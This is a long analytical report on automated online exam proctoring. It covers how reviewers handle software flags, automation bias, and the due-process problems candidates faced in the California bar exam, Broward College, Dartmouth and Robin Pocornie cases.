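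ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, in which faculty had reviewed only 14 percent of flagged sessions. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) reports fuller and more encouraging results. A central office had offered to review Proctorio's alerts for instructors teaching online in autumn 2019, and 73 percent of them declined. Those instructors reviewed 14 percent of the alerts in their courses, while the central office reviewed over 90 percent in the others. If both groups of courses produced similar numbers of alerts, about a third were reviewed overall. The university then made central review the default. Its experience suggests that review happens fairly reliably when specific staff are responsible for it.

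EFF misreports the audit as showing that only 14 percent of faculty members analysed their results. The review rates also can't support its conclusion that instructors were clearly punishing students without watching the videos, perhaps most of the time. An instructor who never opens a report may simply ignore its flags. That doesn't harm honest candidates, but it lets cheating go unpunished, which was the Iowa auditors' concern. The figures show that the promised human review often didn't happen, but not how often anyone acted on an unchecked flag.

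Even a diligent instructor is unlikely to watch much of each recording. ProctorU's estimate of nine hours for a class of 150 taking a 60-minute exam comes to 3.6 minutes per student. Watching every recording in full at normal speed would take 150 hours.

Bergmans and colleagues had expected people to recognise some kinds of cheating better than the software but to have more trouble keeping their attention on the recordings. The reviewers at Twente had only about five students each, but they still reported that watching an entire recording was "very boring" and that it was hard to concentrate for long. All of them switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted.

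### How instructors used the reports

In the three official Louisville cases mentioned earlier, instructors used Respondus Monitor's output only to support an allegation. But *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* also says that instructors often used such output as their main way of finding cheats, and rarely if ever passed those cases to the college's grievance committees. These accounts are anecdotal, and the researchers collected no data on what instructors did with the reports in the study.

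The same flag makes cheating much more probable when there was already good reason to suspect the candidate. In the invented exam, a flag multiplies the odds of cheating by six but raises the probability to only 11 percent. Suppose instead that an instructor has found two nearly identical essays and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a candidate cheated. If the flag is independent of that evidence, it raises the probability to about 86 percent. Yoder-Himes and colleagues accordingly suggest using the software to confirm suspicions or deter cheating, rather than to screen everyone.

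At the University of Colorado Boulder, instructors who used Proctorio and members of the honour code board told a faculty committee that the software's data was not enough to find a student responsible for cheating (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021). But the committee's *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* describes a similar informal practice in which instructors confronted students with the data. The students either offered a plausible explanation or admitted cheating, and the instructors then decided for themselves.

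This may have produced many correct decisions, since an admission is much better evidence than a flag. It also gave students a chance to explain what the recording could not show. But an innocent student had to persuade the person who had raised the suspicion and would also grade the exam. The committee spoke to no students, and enthusiastic users of the software were over-represented among the faculty it consulted.

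Other instructors could not reach a conclusion. For *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), Balash, Korkes and colleagues surveyed 125 instructors at George Washington University, 26 of whom had used proctoring tools. One said there were not enough staff to watch the recordings. Two suspected some of their students had cheated but could not establish which ones. Another stopped using the camera halfway through the course, partly because cheating would be difficult to prove. With so few users, the survey can't show how common these problems were.

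### What a recording can show

One of the six cheating students at Twente used paper notes, photographed something with a phone, sent the picture to a friend and looked up answers on the phone. The reviewer did not catch this student. The recording showed nothing below the chest, so even a person who watched all of it attentively could have missed the cheating. Some of the pictures for the identity check were also too unclear for reviewers to recognise the student.

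Even clear video may not show why a test-taker looked away. Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who work on Duolingo's English test, note in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* that people naturally look at arbitrary spots while thinking. They warn that proctors may therefore judge gaze less consistently than, say, plagiarism, where they can compare texts.

Duolingo found this pattern among its own trained proctors, who agreed more often about plagiarism than about candidates looking away excessively. Disagreement about looking away later fell by more than half on one measure. The company attributes this partly to retraining proctors whose decisions were unusual, such as those who reported too many candidates for looking away. Greater consistency makes a candidate's result less likely to depend on who reviews the recording. But training proctors to agree with the majority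 makes decisions more accurate only if the majority is right.

Better tools can help reviewers find patterns. Shih and colleagues built a display that plots the direction of a candidate's gaze in each frame, so a proctor who sees one suspicious glance can jump to every other glance in the same direction. Repeated glances at one spot might be more informative than a single glance, though the candidate could still be looking at a clock. The researchers proposed testing whether proctors with the display outperform both proctors without it and the software alone. Some vendors claim this advantage for combining people and AI, but the researchers had not yet run the test. Instead, 11 proctors tried the display on 300 sessions and rated it favourably for qualities such as comfort and ease of use.

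McFarland acknowledged the same difficulty when he explained ProctorU's decision. He wrote that people "aren't always very good" at telling normal activity from cheating on video, and that doing so takes training and time. His solution was to have ProctorU's staff review the video. They may well do this better than a busy instructor, but even trained reviewers can't see what the camera did not record.

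### Whether reviewers judge independently of the score

At Twente, Proctorio's score determined how closely the reviewers were supposed to look at each recording. The next table groups the students by their highest score under the default profile.

| Suspicion level | Planned review | Honest students | Cheating students | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Whole recording | 9 | 3 | 1 |
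| 21 to 30 | Marked moments | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 or below | Spot check | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers caught only one of the six cheats, the one with the highest score. She had been talking to a friend over a voice call, and the software had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens, which may have made her recording stand out. Three of the others scored 30 or below, so their reviewers never planned to watch the whole recording. Closer review might not have caught them, because the remaining two scored above 30 and were supposed to get a full review, and the reviewers cleared both.

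A score can also influence how a reviewer interprets what is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

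Participants who had to enter a correction rejected slightly fewer figures, both wrong and right, so they were no less accurate overall. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with sceptics catching more errors than people who liked it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent had no consistent effect.

Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Proctoring is a different task, but reviewers may face a similar problem. They can easily see that a candidate is sitting in a chair the software flagged as empty, but recognising that a movement is a tic, or that the exam rules allowed scratch paper, requires knowledge that the footage doesn't provide.

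*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and the survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice. Members of the general public then switched to a wrong answer on that advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. A trained reviewer who watches a recording before seeing the score might therefore resist a mistaken flag fairly well.

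Most proctoring reviewers see the software's flag before they make their own judgment. The closest evidence about them comes from Duolingo's experiment, described earlier, in which reviewers upheld between 29 and 50 percent of faked alerts. Duolingo also reports that about 90 percent of its proctors agreed with its automated plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. That could mean that the detector is usually right, that proctors tend to defer to it, or both. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who approves every flag also agrees with the software every time.

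ExamSoft hides the AI's conclusions from its reviewers, which should reduce deference to the software. But if reviewers receive only flagged recordings, they can still infer that the software found something. Mixing in unflagged recordings would make this harder to infer. Institutions could also check the time stamps of reviewers' decisions for signs of inattention, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests, though it warns that a single decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. If someone regularly upheld flags within seconds of opening hour-long recordings, the institution would have good reason to doubt those decisions.

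### What it costs a reviewer to clear someone

Beck and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers will lean, at least slightly, towards whichever answer takes less work. In proctoring, which answer is easier depends on the procedure. An instructor has a reason to dismiss a flag if that takes one click and upholding it means preparing a formal case, but a proctor who must justify every dismissal in writing has a reason to uphold flags.

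An instructor can avoid both kinds of paperwork by settling the matter privately, as some did at Louisville and Boulder. This may spare the student a formal investigation, but it also keeps the mistakes out of the university's records, so nobody can count them.

Reviewers may also fear being blamed for clearing a candidate who is later found to have cheated, since that mistake is obvious and can be traced to them. Wrongly upholding a flag carries less risk for the reviewer because the candidate may never be able to prove the error. Iowa's auditors recommended a process to hold instructors accountable for failing to review alerts appropriately. That is reasonable, since unread alerts are useless, but if the institution checks only for missed cheating, instructors may learn that it is safer to uphold a doubtful flag. Checking a sample of upheld flags as well would make the incentives more balanced.

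### Errors that remain after review

Review can remove false positives, but it rarely finds cheats whom the software missed, and it can also remove true positives. McFarland wrote that faculty received 85 percent fewer flagged incidents when a ProctorU proctor was involved. In the invented exam, an 85 percent cut would reduce the 110 flagged candidates to about 17. Those 17 would include all 12 flagged cheats if the proctors never dismissed a true positive, but only about two if they discarded flags at random. The 85 percent figure doesn't show how accurately the proctors chose which flags to discard, and some of the reduction may have come from live proctors correcting candidates' behaviour before it became an incident.

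Unequal flagging also leads to unequal accusations after review. In the earlier example of two invented groups, the software wrongly flagged 98 honest candidates in the first and 294 in the second. If reviewers are equally careful with everyone and uphold 10 percent of false flags, the institution will accuse about 10 honest people in the first group and 29 in the second. Review prevents most of the false accusations, but the second group still faces three times as many. To equalise the numbers, reviewers would have to uphold only about one in 30 false flags in the second group.

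One way to try to correct the software's errors is to tell instructors to examine the videos of darker-skinned students more closely. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that these students would then face more scrutiny than their classmates because of a fault in the software. Reviewers can also add their own biases, such as the favouritism based on nationality that Belzak and colleagues found among human proctors.

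### The California review and its cost

California's bar exam provides the best evidence that human review can correct the software on a large scale. Staff discarded 86 percent of the flags before notifying the candidates, and the State Bar later dropped most of the remaining cases. Some of these decisions may have been wrong, but discarding most of the flags was much more accurate than upholding them would have been.

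The State Bar had staff to review the recordings and a demanding standard of proof, both of which a typical instructor lacks. Reviewing 3,190 recordings at ProctorU's rate of 3.6 minutes each would take 191 hours, and bar exam recordings are much longer than an hour. A licensing body can plan for that work, but an instructor has to fit it around teaching.

The harm fell mainly on the candidates whom the State Bar cleared only after sending them a notice. They had to answer an accusation that could have kept them from practising law. The State Bar's counts do not include these candidates' hours, legal fees or distress, or the worry of candidates who were never accused. The George Washington instructor who gave up on the camera said students were so anxious about it that they emailed to explain any movement they had made.

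An institution might still review too little before sending notices, because it pays for the review but not for the time candidates spend responding. As an invented example, suppose the State Bar had spent another half hour on each of the 432 cases, and this had spared 190 honest candidates a notice that would have taken each of them ten hours to deal with. The extra review would have taken 216 hours of staff time and saved candidates 1,900 hours.

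## What an accused candidate can see, say and prove

If reviewers uphold a mistaken flag, the candidate's own answer is often the last chance to correct it. How much that answer can achieve depends on six features of the procedure:

- Notice of the charge: the institution states what the candidate did, when, and which rule that broke.
- Access to the evidence: the candidate can see the whole recording and all the logs, including parts that might help the defence.
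- Time to answer: the candidate has long enough to study the evidence and find help.
- A burden of proof on the accuser: the institution must show that the candidate cheated, and any remaining doubt counts in the candidate's favour.
- An independent decision: somebody other than the accuser decides.
- A remedy: a cleared candidate gets back the mark, the clean record and, as far as possible, the lost time.

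FIRE, a US group that campaigns for students' rights, gives a similar list in *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation*, and adds that an accused student should have an adviser, preferably a lawyer. These protections depend on one another. Candidates given ten days to answer still need to know which minute of the exam is at issue, and they need that time to make use of a full recording.

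### California's "Chapter 6" notices

After the October 2020 bar exam, the State Bar of California sent each candidate it suspected a "Chapter 6" notice. It told ABA Journal that the notice gave candidates a chance to respond in writing before it made any finding, and was "not a finding of a violation or sanction". Candidates who disagreed with the decision could ask for an administrative hearing, then appeal to the Committee of Bar Examiners and then to the California Supreme Court. The State Bar also required clear and convincing evidence, so its written procedure included most of the six elements.

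The notices gave candidates little detail. One charge was that the candidate's eyes were "not within view of the camera for a prolonged period of time", and another was that the software had detected no audible sound. Joe Patrice of Above the Law, a legal news site, argued that such generic wording meant nobody had looked at the videos. That is probably not true in general, because the State Bar notified only 432 of the 3,190 flagged candidates. But a reviewer who had watched a video could have written down when the candidate's eyes left the picture and for how long, which might have helped the candidate remember an innocent reason, such as dropping a pencil.

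Candidates were supposed to take the exam in silence, so the charge about sound was odd. A recording with no sound at all could mean that the candidate had switched off the microphone or that it had failed. Megan Zavieh, a lawyer for some of the candidates, told ABA Journal that her clients' audio had worked in the mock exam, so they had expected it to work in the real one.

The notices gave candidates ten days to respond, but Zavieh and another lawyer, Erin Joyce, said that some were unsigned and undated. "How do you have 10 days from nothing?" Joyce asked. The State Bar did not directly answer a question about this. Reginald Dulaney, the candidate whose laptop had crashed during the first essay, received his notice on 17 December, at least six weeks after the exam, so his ten days ran over Christmas. Patrice mentioned social media reports that candidates had to respond without seeing their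 videos, though he hoped these were only rumours.

The State Bar withheld an accused candidate's October score until any hearing and appeals were over, and the candidate could not take the February 2021 exam in the meantime. Several law school deans asked it to let these candidates take the exam. Sanctions ranged from a warning to a score of zero and a negative mark in the review of whether a candidate is fit to practise law. An innocent candidate who received only a warning had a reason to accept it, because contesting it would prolong the wait.

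Tennessee's examiners withheld the scores of six of their 677 candidates. Two of the state's law graduates told Paula Schaefer, an associate dean at the University of Tennessee, that the problem was with their audio or video recordings and that their practice tests had produced no flags. ExamSoft then checked the candidates' computers remotely. Such a review could clear a candidate, but the company told ABA Journal that "a given client" could request one, and its clients are the examiners. A candidate may therefore need the examiners who accused them to request the review.

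### A 50-second clip in Florida

Seeing the evidence does not always help an accused student. The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022) describes a 17-year-old at Broward College, a Florida community college, who took a biology exam through Honorlock in February 2022. A few days later, her professor, whom she had never met, emailed to say that Honorlock had flagged her. The professor had reviewed the video and seen her "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions". She received a zero, which would stand if the college found her responsible for academic dishonesty.

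Unusually, the student received some of the evidence, a 50-second clip from a recording of about an hour. In the clip, she scrolls through four questions and seems to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. This supports the claim that she looked down, but because she doesn't answer any of the questions in the clip, it can't show what she did before answering one. The rest of the recording might have helped either side.

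Poor face detection is unlikely to explain this flag. The New York Times ran images from the video through Rekognition, the Amazon program that Honorlock used to detect faces, and the program reported 99.9 percent confidence that a face was present. The software had correctly recorded that the student looked down, and the dispute was about why the student did so.

She told the dean and the professor in a video meeting that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", kept the zero and put a warning on her record. Its spokeswoman could not discuss the case because of privacy law, but said that faculty use their best judgment about Honorlock's reports and that a first warning would not prevent a student from graduating. Honorlock's spokeswoman said that a student's actions can be hard to interpret,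 so the company leaves the interpretation to the school.

### Why a glance or an absence is hard to disprove

The student could not deny looking down. To clear herself, she had to prove that there were no notes or phone below the edge of the picture, where the camera had not recorded. Her explanation was plausible, but a student who had been reading notes could have given the same one. An explanation that honest and cheating candidates are equally likely to give does not change the odds of cheating, even if it is true.

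Other recordings could provide better evidence. Suppose that 80 percent of honest candidates flagged for looking down also do so when hidden notes would give them no advantage, such as in an open-book quiz, but only 20 percent of flagged cheats do. Finding this habit would divide the odds that a flagged candidate cheated by four, which in the invented exam used earlier would lower the probability from 11 percent to about 3 percent. But the institution or the vendor usually holds those recordings, and the candidate may not know that they exist or that they would help.

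A gap in the recording is even harder to explain, because the charge is based on the same missing material that might have cleared the candidate. A candidate whose face was out of view for three minutes has no video of themselves for that time, and one whose microphone failed has no recording to show that the room was quiet. By the time a notice arrives, the candidate may not remember the moment.

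Candidates can sometimes find the missing evidence elsewhere. Phone records, for example, could confirm Dulaney's calls for technical support. But his notice accused him of using an electronic device, and he had used one, so proving the calls would give him an excuse without disproving the charge.

The Florida college's finding raises a similar difficulty. A student accused of dishonesty can defend herself by showing that she did not cheat, but if the offence is failing to follow directions, looking down may be enough to convict her. An institution can reasonably enforce exam rules without proving intent, just as an exam hall can forbid phones even when they are switched off. However, The New York Times summarised the relevant rule as a ban on looking offscreen to read notes, and the clip showed no notes. A zero is also a heavy penalty for a glance that may have had nothing to do with cheating.

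### Activity logs at Dartmouth's medical school

In March 2021, Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of cheating on remote exams. The evidence came from activity logs in Canvas, a website where professors post assignments and students submit them, not from camera proctoring. Outsiders could test the school's central claim that a person, not a machine, had generated the logged activity.

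The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) explains how the school reached its accusations. Students took exams on a locked-down device and had to keep a backup device nearby. After a faculty member reported possible cheating, a committee asked the school's technology staff to check whether students had used the backup device to look at course material. The staff searched for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a page related to the exam question. They found 38 potential cases, and the committee dropped some because a professor had told students to use Canvas.

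A phone or tablet that is still logged in to Canvas can generate activity when nobody is using it, as EFF and the newspaper both pointed out after examining how the system worked. The school said it had discounted automated activity and hired a legal consulting firm to validate the analysis. But the staff had searched more than 3,000 exams, so even a rare coincidence could produce many suspects. If idle devices created the pattern in only 1 percent of exams, for example, the search would find about 30 innocent matches.

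Dartmouth's notices were more specific than California's. Each student received a spreadsheet listing the exam, the question number, the times and the Canvas pages. But the students did not receive the wording of the questions, the complete logs or the time spent on each page. Nor were they told whether Canvas had marked the activity as automatic, which might have settled the matter. One professor reported that the pages used against his student contained nothing relevant to the questions, which shows how much comparing the two could help a defence.

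The dean, Duane Compton, said that the students had received all the data on which the charges were based. They could have received all of that data without receiving the data most likely to refute the charges. Six students told the newspaper about limits on their defence, including less than 48 hours to respond and two minutes to speak at an online hearing. The committee that had ordered the search also brought the charges and decided the cases.

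Nine of the ten students who received sanctions had pleaded guilty. According to Valley News, a local newspaper, the committee recommended expelling three. Sirey Zhang, a first-year student, said that he had not cheated but had pleaded guilty because the student affairs office suggested that remorse would lead to a better outcome. Compton denied that the office had advised students who maintained their innocence to plead guilty.

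A confession is strong evidence only if innocent people rarely confess. Suppose 90 percent of guilty students and 10 percent of innocent ones confess. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a confession makes guilt 90 percent likely. If a promise of leniency raises those shares to 95 and 60 percent, a confession makes guilt only 61 percent likely. The admissions that instructors at Boulder received after confronting students with Proctorio's data could be weak evidence for the same reason, depending on what the instructors said would happen to students who denied cheating.

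Compton argued in the spring that dismissing so many cases showed how careful the committee had been. The dismissals do show that the committee did not accept every match. But it had already charged at least two of those students, and it was corrected because they understood the technology well enough to explain in time that the committee had mistaken automatic activity for their own.

In June 2021, Compton dismissed all the remaining charges and apologised. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021), a New York Times story carried by Boston.com, reports that the students' academic records would not be affected. Compton attributed the reversal to new information from the company that provides Canvas. The dismissals do not prove that all the students were innocent, and a school spokeswoman had said in April that several had admitted cheating. In Times Higher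 Education's *Universities overreacting to online cheating, experts warn*, the academic integrity specialist Camilla Roberts says that data from such systems can help identify possible cheating. This is compatible with the criticism of Dartmouth, because evidence can justify an investigation without being strong enough to justify an expulsion.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint against VU Amsterdam

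Robin Pocornie complained that proctoring software had discriminated against her, though nobody had accused her of cheating. Because she brought the complaint, the burden of proof started with her instead of with the university. Like an accused candidate, she had to show why the software had behaved as it did during her own exams.

Pocornie, who is Black, took exams at home for a master's degree in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, which checked for a face before showing the questions. She often received the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times during an exam she lost access to the questions and had to log in again. Wired's *This Student Is Taking On ‘Biased’ Exam Software* (2023) reports that the software detected her only when she shone a lamp close to her face. She left it on during exams because she feared being removed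 if she turned it off.

She then spent more than a year looking for an official who would take her concerns seriously. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* reports that the student ombudsman would not take up her complaint and failed to direct her to the right authority.

When the university did respond, it denied that the software discriminated. In *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan* (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, 2022), a written exchange with a member of parliament, the Dutch education minister said that VU had relied on a confidential study by the software company. The university had told him it examined the complaint with great care. According to Erasmus Magazine, a university magazine in Rotterdam, VU thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. Other students had also had trouble logging in, and nobody else had made a similar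 complaint about skin colour. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence, though, since students may not know why a login failed, and Pocornie's experience suggests that complaining was difficult.

She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints but cannot make binding rulings, impose fines or award damages. In December 2022, it issued an interim ruling in her favour, which it described in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). The Institute found enough evidence to presume that the software had discriminated, but it made no final finding and gave the university ten weeks to rebut the presumption.

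Three things persuaded the Institute. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble several times. Research showed that face detection generally worked less well for people with darker skin. And VU had supplied too little verifiable evidence against discrimination, because nobody could inspect the vendor's external audit and VU's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students.

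The Institute accepted general research because Pocornie could not effectively examine the software herself. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under the case law of the EU's highest court, a lack of transparency can help shift the burden of proof to the other side. Without that shift, the burden would stay with the party that has the least information. *The burden of proof in EU anti-discrimination law* (2026) argues that the right to equal treatment would be "largely illusory" if complainants had to carry the whole burden.

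VU responded with a statistical report on the login data. Proctorio later published its own summary, reporting that Pocornie got into each of 15 exams within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes. (Wired counts ten exams.) During that delay, she and a Proctorio agent identified her glasses as the problem in a chat, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them.

In October 2023, the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her. It concluded that she had experienced no more problems than other students, and that the delay and the restart had other causes, such as a poor connection or her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* reports that the Institute also said Proctorio or similar software might lead to discrimination in other situations.

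The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom disputed this outcome in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). The group had analysed VU's report for Pocornie's supporters, and objected that a VU professor had written it and that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. It also criticised the Institute for considering only her case and not how the software worked in general. Pocornie was disappointed for the same reason, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023).

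The chat is good evidence about the two-minute delay because it dates from the exam, before any legal dispute. The comparison of login times is less convincing. Pocornie's central complaint was that she needed a lamp in her face while her white classmates did not. If the lamp worked, her login times would look normal even if the software needed much more light to detect her than them. Glasses and skin tone may not be entirely separate explanations either, since a bright lamp close to the face can cause glare on the lenses. A direct test of her complaint would have compared how much light she and other students needed.

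The Institute upheld the other part of her complaint. *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in the university's independent newspaper Ad Valvas, reports that VU had waited seven months to deal with her complaint and that the Institute considered this delay racial discrimination. The Institute's earlier rulings require institutions to handle discrimination complaints carefully. The Institute did not fault VU for not testing the software in advance, because the university had been under pressure in the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

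In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to Pocornie and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider whether to hold remote exams. This might help later students but could do little about her own exams, which had begun three years earlier.

### From a group's error rate to one exam session

The Institute's two rulings are compatible because it answered a different question in each. Research on face detection can show that software fails more often for darker-skinned people as a group, but not why it failed for Pocornie on a particular day. Hilde Weerts, who examined such evidence for the Institute, makes this distinction in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), explaining that accuracy measured across a group describes how reliable the software is for that group as a whole.

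Group evidence can still be a reasonable starting point for an individual case. Suppose a webcam check fails 5 percent of the time for lighter-skinned students and 15 percent of the time for darker-skinned students in otherwise similar conditions. Of every 15 failures in the second group, five would have happened anyway and ten result from the software's poorer performance. If all we know is that a darker-skinned student had a failure, the chance that unequal detection caused it is therefore about two-thirds:

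chance that unequal detection caused the failure = (15% − 5%) ÷ 15% ≈ 67%

Details of the session can change that estimate. If the student takes off her glasses and passes immediately, the glasses become a more likely cause. Shifting the burden of proof works in roughly the same way. General evidence creates a presumption, which the institution can rebut with specific evidence.

It is much harder to use one student's record to show that she faced no disadvantage. With the invented rates above, and assuming independent failures, a student with a 5 percent failure rate has an 83 percent chance of at most one failure in 15 logins. A student with three times that rate, 15 percent, still has a 32 percent chance. The chances of exactly one failure are even closer, at about 37 and 23 percent, so that record favours equal treatment by only about 1.6 to one. Even if Pocornie's record resembled those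 of her classmates, the software could have put her at a substantial disadvantage.

Data on a larger group would make the answer clearer, but one candidate can't obtain it. VU had the other students' login records, and Proctorio had the audit. Privacy law may give Pocornie a claim to her own records but not to her classmates'. Even with everyone's login times, she would also have needed their skin tones and lighting, which the researchers at Louisville had to classify from photographs and recordings.

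A parliamentary inquiry concluded that judges who see one case at a time cannot detect patterns of discrimination, according to *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022* (2023), the Institute's review of Dutch equality law. The inquiry was discussing government decisions, but the reasoning also applies to tribunals that hear exam cases. If many students brought a case together, they could ask for data about the whole group. *From data subjects to data suspects*, a legal analysis of proctoring cases, lists the effectiveness of such collective action among the issues that still need attention.

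An institution that accuses someone should also not treat evidence about a group as proof about an individual. If a vendor proved that 90 percent of the candidates its software flags have cheated, that would justify looking closely at a flagged recording, but it would not show whether a particular candidate had cheated.

### What successful candidates had in common

In the best-known cases, candidates did better when they had outside help before the final decision.

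| Case | Outside support | Technical help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California candidates | Lawyers for some, law school deans | None reported for most | 379 of 432 notices dropped by January 2021 |
| Florida student | A newspaper, after the decision | A newspaper, after the decision | Zero and warning stood |
| Dartmouth students | FIRE, faculty and classmates | EFF and a newspaper | All charges dismissed |
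| Robin Pocornie | Racism and Technology Center | Bits of Freedom | Complaint upheld only on how VU handled it |

Technical help mattered most at Dartmouth, where experts could show that a device might produce the suspicious data by itself. No expert could establish what the Florida student was looking at. Cooper Quintin of EFF suggested in The New York Times that schools have outside experts review the evidence in cheating cases. This would give other students some of the help that EFF gave the Dartmouth students, but it would be more useful in disputes about device logs than in disputes about where a student was looking.

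Lawyers do not seem to have been essential in California. When ABA Journal spoke to Zavieh and Joyce in December 2020, they together had 27 clients with Chapter 6 notices. Even if the State Bar cleared all 27, they would make up 7 percent of the 379 people whose notices it had dropped by January. Others may have hired different lawyers, or hired one later, but many were probably cleared on their own written answers. A candidate may need less outside help if the institution has to meet a demanding standard of proof and is willing to change its mind.

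These cases are also a selected sample. The Florida student asked the newspaper not to print her name because of the stigma of cheating, and five of the six Dartmouth students who spoke to it feared reprisals. Others in their position presumably never contacted a reporter. Students who did cheat have even less reason to seek publicity, so press reports probably undercount the accused and overrepresent the innocent among them. The reports show how a procedure can fail, but the share of cases that end in exoneration is not an estimate of how often accusations are wrong. California's figures are more useful for that purpose because they cover everyone who received a notice.

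## Why institutions bought the software, kept it or dropped it

An institution that relies on proctoring software can clear someone who cheated or accuse someone who did not. A false accusation mainly harms the person accused, while undetected cheating harms many people. Honest candidates look worse by comparison, employers trust the qualification less, clients may hire an incompetent lawyer, and the institution loses credibility if the cheating becomes known.

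One California candidate who received a Chapter 6 notice after the October 2020 bar exam had already worked as an attorney for a large law firm. She told Bloomberg Tax that she had worried about having to report the accusation to the officials who judge applicants' character, but her lawyer made sure she didn't have to. She still asked the outlet not to name her because she feared harm to her career. The State Bar paid for the time its staff spent on her case, but it did not bear these consequences.

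### How the costs affect the threshold

Someone who weighed everybody's costs would accuse a candidate only if the expected harm of letting a cheat go exceeded the expected harm of accusing an honest person. That gives a threshold:

accuse if the probability of cheating > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed cheat)

The next table uses invented costs. A false accusation does 90 units of harm in total and a missed cheat does 10.

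| Whose costs count | False accusation | Missed cheat | Accuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The institution's, if it bears all the harm of missed cheating | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| The institution's, if it bears a fifth of that harm | 5 | 2 | 71% |

In the second row, the institution bears only 5 of the 90 units, perhaps as staff time spent on an appeal, so it would accuse people who were almost twice as likely to be honest as to have cheated. The third row is less extreme because honest candidates and the public also bear most of the harm from missed cheating. The threshold is too low whenever the institution bears a smaller share of the harm from false accusations than of the harm from missed cheating. This is probably more common at licensing bodies, whose main product is a trustworthy licence, than in ordinary university courses.

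An institution may prefer to flag many recordings and only glance at each one, because this is cheap and may still deter people who are thinking of cheating. HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht tells students in its *F.A.Q* that reviewers look only at the moments when Proctorio detected "abnormal behaviour". The university defines such behaviour separately for each exam, which should prevent some pointless flags. But a reviewer who sees only those moments may miss an innocent explanation elsewhere in the recording.

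The incentive reverses if staff have to review every flagged recording properly, because each extra flag then costs the institution money and gives it a reason to flag fewer people. The institution also has less reason to risk false accusations if it has to pay damages for them, or if the standard of proof is high enough that weak cases fail and waste its time. Competition could help where candidates can choose another course or test, but someone who wants a California law licence can't choose another state's bar exam.

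This argument also treats the institution as a single decision-maker, but instructors who have to review flags in their own time may ignore them, as many did at Iowa.

### The case for buying it in 2020

Institutions had good reasons to supervise exams in some way. Bergmans and colleagues, who are not advocates of Proctorio, argue that without reliable testing a university cannot assess its students and its diplomas become essentially worthless. Honest students lose the most, since they did the work the diploma is supposed to certify. Licensing exams also protect clients and patients who cannot judge a professional's competence for themselves.

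Institutions also had very little time. Maastricht University's *A closer look at proctoring* (2021) says that the Dutch university postponed some exams when the first lockdown began, but had to keep students from falling behind. Two of its faculties tried supervising exams over ordinary video calls and found this too complex. The university then held a tender and contracted Proctorio in September 2020.

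California's admissions director, Amy Nuñez, similarly defended the October 2020 bar exam, saying that the alternative "would have been to halt the exam". This was largely true, although the state did offer a partial alternative. According to the California State Auditor (2021), recent law graduates could apply for a provisional licence to practise under a supervising lawyer, and the State Bar had approved about 700 of some 1,500 applications by February 2021. The programme made the delay less harmful, but it did not replace the exam and was due to end in June 2022.

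The emergency explains why institutions held exams remotely, but it explains less about how they used the software. A university could record an exam without ranking students by suspicion, or restrict proctoring to the exams that most needed it. Tilburg University, also in the Netherlands, did something like the latter. Its magazine, Univers, reports that Tilburg introduced Proctorio "in a limited way" after more than 5,000 people had signed a petition against it.

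### Whether being watched deters cheating

Software that rarely catches anyone could still be worth buying if it discouraged cheating. The best-known evidence comes from Dendir and Maxwell's *Cheating in online courses* (2020), the comparison of 648 students mentioned earlier, which found average scores 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* puts the gap at 18.6 points in economics and 13.5 in geography.

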